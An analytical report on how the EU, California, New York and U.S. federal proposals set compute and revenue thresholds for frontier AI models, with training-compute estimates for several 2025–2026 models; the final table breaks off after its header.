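If the number of models above 10^26 grew steadily between the 2027 and 2030 figures, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028. That is nearly 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median, but well within their range.

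Epoch AI's itemised list stops in mid-2025, so it allows only a partial test of these forecasts. The median forecast of ten models above 10^26 by 2026 looks a little high. By August 2025, the likely candidates were Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and perhaps GPT-4.5, but probably not GPT-5. Reaching ten would have required six or seven more releases that year. The assumed growth in training compute has held up, since Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it was fivefold a year. Going from 33 models above 10^25 to 165 by the end of 2028 would take about 38 new ones a year, twice the pace of 2024 and early 2025. That isn't implausible, because Kumar and Manning expected each year to bring more than the last.

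For August 2025 to August 2026, Erben and colleagues made their own projection of 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, a range that would fit almost any outcome. They also mentioned aggressive projections of hundreds of models by 2026. In April 2026, however, Bertuzzi still wrote that "tens of models" would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

None of these figures is an estimate of how many models the AI Act will cover. Some Chinese developers offer models only outside the European Union, and the Act does not apply to those models. But it can apply to heavily modified versions of existing models, which the forecasts leave out.

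### Opposite complaints in early 2025

By early 2025, people were calling the European threshold outdated for opposite reasons. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had matched or approached leading models with less than half of 10^25 FLOP, which suggested that the threshold was too high or that compute was the wrong measure. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary from February, efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. The alternatives being discussed were qualitative criteria and rules that apply to a developer rather than to each of its models.

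The French government had already urged the Commission to revise the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August 2025, when the duties for developers would begin (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The request was in a document dated 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have been a reaction to that model. The document was part of France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU rules, and it also asked for more support for European AI start-ups.

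By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Mistral was the obvious beneficiary. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both of its models from the presumption of systemic risk, and even 2 × 10^25 would have exempted the smaller one.

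DeepSeek's R1 was below the threshold, so raising the threshold would not have covered it. Lowering it far enough to cover R1 would have brought in many more companies, some of them European.

### The advice to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues made the most detailed argument for a higher threshold in their 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They wrote as outside experts, and the study carries a note that it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They weighed algorithmic progress, a reason to lower the threshold over time, against two reasons to raise it: a regulator can examine only a limited number of models, and society adapts to what models can do, sometimes with the help of other AI models.

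They recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover more than the 10 to 20 models they were aiming for, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models above it, how much more capable recent models were, and evidence of algorithmic progress.

Each review would have to look ahead. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they roughly double in six months, so a threshold that fits on the day of the review is soon too low. Training a model takes two to six months, and a rule change during that time should not put a developer above the threshold if it started below. Erben and colleagues therefore suggested that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. They preferred to give the job to a permanent body of experts, which could build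 its own knowledge and react to surprises between reviews.

The number they proposed did not fit their own aim very well at the time. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 had numerical estimates:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate at or above it | European models among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 0 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only ten models even if all eight without a figure were above it, and Epoch AI put o3 well below it. To cover 10 to 20 models in mid-2025, the threshold would have had to be between 2 and 5 × 10^25. By Epoch AI's median forecast, 10^26 would cover about ten models by 2026 and 30 a year later, so it would have met the aim for about a year. Twice-yearly reviews would have dealt with this, but a single move to 10^26 without them would only have postponed the problem.

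The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Code's safety rules said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

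Their assumption was about companies, though, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve companies. Each company also does much of the work under the code, such as writing a safety framework, only once. The assumption still held in mid-2025, even though there were many more models than the handful the Commission had in mind in 2023.

The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, add thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. They also wanted a larger regulator, with 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36, or about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

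### What a higher threshold would have missed

The chairs gave three examples of the most advanced models on the European market: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have excluded o3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4, although the chairs thought the rules were meant for such models.

A higher threshold could also have excluded models that developers themselves considered potentially dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-5, which it treated as high-risk in biology, in August 2025, the month the European duties began. If the Commission had followed the advice to raise the threshold by then, the presumption would probably not have applied to GPT-5.

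If the threshold is too low, a developer has to notify the Commission about a harmless model and argue that it poses no systemic risk. This costs money, but most of the companies on Epoch AI's list could afford it. If the threshold is too high, a model that does pose systemic risk can fall below it, and nothing happens unless the Commission notices the model and designates it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold set too high could weaken the oversight of "potentially transformative systems".

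Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is also less strict than it looks. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. In terms of capability, the threshold has therefore risen 27-fold, and raising it to 10^26 would make that 270-fold.

Erben and colleagues based part of their case on training compute growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they considered the measurements very uncertain. If Ho's later best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year is right, algorithms are improving faster than compute is growing. Erben and colleagues had said that compute thresholds could fail in that situation, because the regulator would have to lower the threshold and add conditions, such as a development date, to keep old models out.

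These objections are strong against raising the threshold to 10^26 but weaker against a smaller increase. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have removed nine models in mid-2025, including both of Inflection's and Aramco's, and, as far as the estimates show, kept every model that Anthropic or OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology. Raising the threshold also makes sense if the Commission is willing to designate individual models below it. A quick way to contest the presumption would have helped companies like Mistral without exempting anyone else. Bertuzzi reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported such a mechanism along with a revised threshold.

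### What the July 2025 guidelines settled

The European Commission left the threshold at 10^25 when the duties began, but its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, on 18 July, clarified how to apply it. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

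The guidelines introduced a second, lower compute threshold. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP just to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing.

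The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation that spring, but changed it after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. It could make this change in a few months because the value appears only in guidelines. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and changing it requires a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt on its own but the European Parliament or the member states can block.

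Deciding which computation to count was harder. Erben and colleagues had proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters. This principle is simple but gives awkward results for synthetic data. Generating a text does not itself update any parameters, and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. But Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data among the methods that improve a model before release, and the Commission followed the recital for private synthetic data.

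Combined models are another difficult case. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the total is 10^26, but the result may be no more capable than a model trained with much less. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest of the ten. They admitted that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

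Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant. It then counts as the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. To be significant, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that a small change should not burden them with all of a developer's duties.

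Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third as much, to modify it before becoming a provider. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is fixed at a third of the European threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because Meta disclosed its training compute, others can use almost four times as much compute to modify the model without becoming providers as they could if Meta had kept the figure secret.

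The one-third rule suits ordinary fine-tuning, but a company can greatly improve a model's reasoning with much less compute than that. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5 per cent of V3's chip time, so another company could have done it and stayed far below a third. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but the company would have had little reason to expect that.

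### From a planned briefing to enforcement

In July 2025, the Commission seemed close to changing the threshold itself. Bertuzzi reported that it would brief member states on its plan on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, which represents their governments. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its broader reform of digital rules. This made sense because it could update the threshold by itself through a delegated act, while the reform would need months of negotiation.

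No update followed that autumn. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February 2026, which lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The top priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. The Commission gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether it would postpone them beyond 2026. It thus planned to review the threshold before the criteria that might supplement it, even though DeepSeek's results had strengthened the case for those criteria.

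By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without making the rules unpredictable. Companies had been preparing for the existing threshold for more than two years, which was a reason for caution. But the Act requires an update when one is necessary, and outside experts writing for the Joint Research Centre had recommended one in 2025.

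The broader reform became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI but, according to the National Law Review, kept the original timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers therefore took effect on 2 August, with the threshold for systemic risk still at 10^25 FLOP. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator.

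*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the number of recent safety incidents, where they had affected the European Union, and what the companies had changed in response. Both companies would have had models with systemic risk under any proposed threshold, so the debate about the threshold made little difference to these early inquiries.

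The reliability of the companies' own figures was a more pressing concern. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the strictest duties depended on what developers declared. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute. To check compute figures, Erben and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that developers calculate their compute both from the hardware and from the model's design, and that the regulator investigate models that performed unusually well for the amount declared. These investigations would include efficient developers as well as dishonest ones, but a regulator has good reason to look at both.

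As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by delegated act. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's account of the meeting mentions a review of technological developments, help for small companies and national experience with the Act, but no decision on the threshold.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission could also respond to models like DeepSeek-R1 by using its power to designate individual models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from an independent scientific panel. The Act's criteria include a model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. For example, a model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Joint Research Centre's group of outside experts studied how to identify high-impact capabilities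 and use reach as a criterion, so the Commission has had some technical groundwork for such decisions since 2025.

Erben and colleagues recommended a higher threshold, reasoning that it didn't have to be perfect because the Commission could add individual models. They regarded lowering the threshold as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models along with the few that mattered.

But designation does not deter the developer of a model that nobody has examined, and it normally comes too late to impose duties during training. The Commission needs evidence of what a model can do or how widely people use it, and little such evidence exists before release. It also has to gather that evidence itself, whereas a company above the threshold must notify the Commission. With a small evaluation team, the Commission can investigate a few prominent models at most.

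There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but no such list appears to be public yet. The list would let outsiders see any designations and check estimates like Epoch AI's. R1 would have been an obvious candidate for designation in early 2025, when it was close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. But the duties did not begin until that August, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year, by which time R1 was no longer among the most advanced models.

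## How California came to keep 10^26 after the federal order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. His administration adopted what Koonin (2026) calls a "light touch" approach that put innovation and competitiveness first. The revocation ended both the duty to report models above 10^26 FLOP and the Commerce Department's task of keeping that threshold up to date.

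By Epoch AI's estimates, no developer released a model above 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a possible exception. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that outsiders don't know whether any model in OpenAI's o-series crossed the threshold. But Epoch AI estimates that the later o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so o1 was probably below the threshold.

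The order also covered training under way or planned. Training a large model takes two to six months, so xAI very probably began training Grok-3 while the order still applied. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok-3, and it may have exceeded the threshold too. So at least one company probably owed the government a report. The order required companies to inform the government but not the public, so the release dates don't show whether any company filed one.

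### What the working group advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It distinguished four kinds of threshold, which differ in how early a developer can know its position:

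| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Before training |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, by estimate |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

The group's general advice was to pick the measure that fits the law's purpose. A revenue or staff limit suits a law meant to spare start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse, though the results come too late for rules about training.

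The group considered ordinary developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and possibly risky model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were small by some measures, such as head count. A test of company size could also cover huge firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The group advised against relying on compute alone, because algorithms were improving and models were doing more of their reasoning at the time of use. It thought compute would work best as an easy first filter, if legislators used it. It also recommended that legislators have a way to change the number and to replace the measure altogether, whichever measure they chose.

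In their comments on the draft, Arnold and Bernardo had urged the group to put even more weight on updating (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, 2025). They thought legislators would probably leave it out unless someone championed it, partly for fear that an agency would extend the law far beyond its original purpose. They proposed stating that purpose in the law, so that an agency could, for example, add only models that were the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increased a named risk. They also wanted reviews on a fixed schedule by a body with enough expertise.

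### From the July draft to the signed law

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, also wrote its successor, SB 53. The early July 2025 version of the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties also covered its other foundation models, including small ones, unless it explained why a model posed no material risk. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General could change the definition by regulation.

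The draft also contained a finding that 10^26 "captures the current frontier of foundation model development". This was not true, since several of the leading models of mid-2025 were probably trained with less compute than that. The enacted law omits the finding.

Legislators then added a revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, presents this as a response to the working group's warning about using compute alone. To count as a large developer, a company would now also need more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure the committee took from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. The working group had wanted a second measure alongside compute, but it had cautioned against this kind of measure.

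Wiener narrowed the bill again in September to meet objections from opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The revenue test rose to $500 million, and the bill no longer covered models below 10^26 operations, even those made by large companies. The Attorney General could no longer adjust the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology would advise the legislature once a year.

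The same analysis lists o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. At least three of these were probably trained with too little compute to meet the bill's own definition. The committee explains at length why it wanted a revenue test and regular advice, but it says little about why 10^26 was the right number, beyond noting that SB 1047 had used it and that it was ten times the European threshold.

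The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model. Counting the later stages matters more as post-training takes up a larger share of the total. The definition does not mention operations used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission counts these if the data are private, so the same model could have a lower total in California than in Europe.

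A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the company itself to use, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold.

All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against employees who report them. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have additional duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of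 the risks from using their models internally. The committee describes the fines, up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large frontier developers, so smaller ones apparently face no fine for ignoring the duties that apply to all developers.

### What the revenue test repairs

The revenue test mainly deals with the falling price of compute. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of 10^26 operations will drop from Clark's $104 million in 2024 to about $39 million in 2027. A company with far less than $500 million in revenue could afford that, and it would have only the lighter duties. The compute test addresses half of the working group's objection to developer-level thresholds, because a supermarket chain with billions in revenue isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model.

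But the revenue test can only remove companies from the heavier duties, so it doesn't extend those duties to capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, but its gpt-oss-120b took only 3 to 6 per cent of the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so OpenAI's framework doesn't have to cover it. The July draft would have covered such a model once OpenAI had trained any other model above the threshold. The law now only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

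The test also only weakly covers a start-up that has raised a lot of money but has few customers. At Clark's price, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $310 million, which investors can provide long before a company has much revenue. Such a company's model could be among the most capable in the world, yet it would have only the lighter duties until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million.

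The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. In a letter that the committee reproduces, they cited DeepSeek and the working group's caution about developer-level thresholds. Their principle was sound, but DeepSeek was a poor example, because R1 was so far below 10^26 that the bill would not have covered it even without the revenue test. Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption for smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models. That was fair as a generalisation, but it is weakest for well-funded start-ups founded mainly to build such models.

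Legislators knew about the gap and declared in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued the opposite in July 2025, in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had just co-led the working group. They wanted lawmakers to regulate large AI companies themselves, regardless of which models they trained. Their example of a trigger was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development for broadly capable AI. They stressed that the amount was only illustrative and that a law could count spending on compute alone.

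Part of their case is that compute now measures capability poorly. SB 1047's supporters had expected the next generation of models to be much larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI's next advance was o1, and even the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. In future, training compute could also become hard to define. If training fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated steps count. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of that use might count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

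They also argue that some dangers don't belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could run hundreds of small models together as one system. Or it might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be riskier than either alone. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly. Regulating each product separately makes more sense for drugs, which stay much the same after approval.

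Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid the need for a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this as a trigger for now. Researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, and developers would have a reason not to look for them.

The working group's objections apply to this proposal only in part. Spending on AI research separates AI companies from other large businesses much better than head count or total revenue does. But a spending threshold would still miss an efficient developer, and DeepSeek mainly showed how efficient a developer can be. Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo had preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They considered compute clear, hard to evade and still strongly correlated with capability. For the same reasoning time, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. They wanted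 to add capability tests as a second step, because such tests are closer to the actual risk.

The two approaches fail in different cases:

| Case | SB 53, early July draft | SB 53 as signed | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Covered, once OpenAI has trained any model above 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if DeepSeek spends over $1 billion a year |
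| Start-up with no revenue and one model at 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered only if it spends over $1 billion a year |

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that spending is the better test for large companies, since it covers everything they do. But it is no better than a compute threshold at finding a capable model from a company that spends little. A spending test also needs its own definitions, such as which research counts, and companies would have the same incentive to stay just below it. Its advantage is that the list of companies near the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models, so legislators would not have to revise the test as often.

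Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a compromise in which training a large model triggers duties that apply to the whole company. SB 53 does this to a limited extent. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance and the protection of model weights, but only in connection with its frontier models.

### New York and Congress

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the bill originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. The bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Legislators chose spending as the test because most AI developers did not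 yet have much revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order* (2026).

The distillation clause addressed a gap that both the Californian and the European definitions leave open. At Clark's price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have applied to models with a twentieth of the compute of an ordinary frontier model. But the larger model had to be above 10^26, and a start-up that copied a frontier model for $6 million would still have been exempt because its total spending was far below $100 million.

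The distillation clause does not seem to have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition of amendments that replaced much of its text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, defines those models simply as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties again depend on $500 million in revenue. Skadden still listed the distillation clause in January 2026, before the amendments became law that spring. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

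Federal action could overturn the California and New York laws. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that sought to override state regulation of AI, and his administration later asked Congress for a national framework. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both laws as possible prime targets for a challenge.

A federal law might still keep the number. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and counts later training. Its financial tests are closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. A "large" frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, a much lower revenue threshold than California's. A well-funded start-up with modest sales would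 therefore qualify. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue, would also have to undergo assessments by licensed outside organisations.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The Under Secretary would have to choose numbers that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. These requirements conflict if algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations at one review would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to match.

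*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes a federal law with a threshold that combines 10^26 operations with $100 million in training costs over the past year. The regulator would adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle as it became less accurate, and eventually define frontier models by capability.

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
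| SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue, for heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million, or distillation for over $5 million | $100 million in total on frontier training |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue, for heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10^26 | $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue over three years |
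| ARI | 10^26 | $100 million in training costs over the past year |

Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to intervene in model releases without a published threshold. In August 2026, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

### The review due by January 2027

California's own chance to reconsider the number comes at the start of 2027. By 1 January, and every year after that, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology lists what it must take into account:

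- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can check the result.

Compute meets the last three criteria better than tests of capability do. Revenue also meets them well, especially for companies that publish audited accounts. The department must also adopt any definition in federal law as far as it fits the purposes of SB 53, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department would have a strong reason to keep 10^26 in its review.

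Like the European law, SB 53 doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. It calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours raising the threshold. But when the Assembly committee explained the review, it mentioned more efficient training, which is a reason to lower it. The committee also expected that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities.

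The department invited public comments and considered only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which has to pass a bill to change any definition. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's order first set the 10^26 threshold.

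## What models trained below the thresholds could do in 2026

Training the strongest open-weight models of 2025 took less than half the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Their successors in 2026 were much larger. Among them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at that threshold and Kimi K3 has probably passed it. Neither seems to be anywhere near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the last 3 per cent

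DeepSeek released previews of two new models in the spring of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes both as mixtures of experts. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, and DeepSeek trained them on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The formula from the design gives:

V4-Flash: 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro: 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

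V4-Flash is clearly below both thresholds. V4-Pro's estimated compute is only 3 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate covers only pre-training. Post-training on the scale of R1's, which took about 5 per cent as much chip time as training V3, would put V4-Pro above the threshold. The formula also gave an estimate about 6 per cent too low for Llama 3.1 405B, and a similar correction would be enough to put V4-Pro above 10^25.

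How much of V4-Pro's post-training counts toward its compute total under the European rules is partly a legal question. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or work with tools, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. This model wrote its own answers and learned to give each token the probability that the specialists would have given it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the training of "parent" models in distillation, and the specialists look very much like parents. If the exclusion applies to them, much of the reinforcement learning behind V4-Pro's abilities does not count toward the total.

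The Commission also accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. DeepSeek could therefore report anything from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith, and nobody could say with confidence whether V4-Pro is above or below the threshold.

### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, which is more than twice as many as in V4-Pro. It gives no number of training tokens. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, adds that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips or the chip-hours either. Neither method of estimating compute works without these inputs, but the formula does show how many tokens K3 would have needed to reach the European threshold:

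10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion tokens

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the same number of tokens, training K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as V4-Pro. But developers have been using more data with each generation, and with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, K3 would have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training adds to either figure. K3 has therefore very probably passed 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as V4-Pro, which is hard to believe.

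Moonshot would have had enough chips to reach 10^25 operations. The Next Web reports that it had access to 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, through an arrangement with Alibaba. At the H100's 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform 10^25 operations in about a week. Some Hopper chips made for China are much slower, and 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot had thousands of H100-class chips. With 3,000 of those, the same computation would take about seven weeks.

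Training compute is harder to estimate for other leading models of 2026. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. The most detailed outside report on it, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), does not give its training compute. GLM-5.1 has 754 billion parameters in total, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, uses the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5 per cent), and was trained on as much data as V4-Pro, its pre-training took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. All three assumptions are guesses, but their combined error would have to be fairly large to put the model far above 10^25.

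The open-weight model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an easier case, even though it dates from November. It has 23 billion active parameters and would need 72 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. Among American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini plausibly falls below 10^25 FLOP, but the only evidence is its name and low price.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Position | Source of the inputs |
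|---|---|---|---|---|---|
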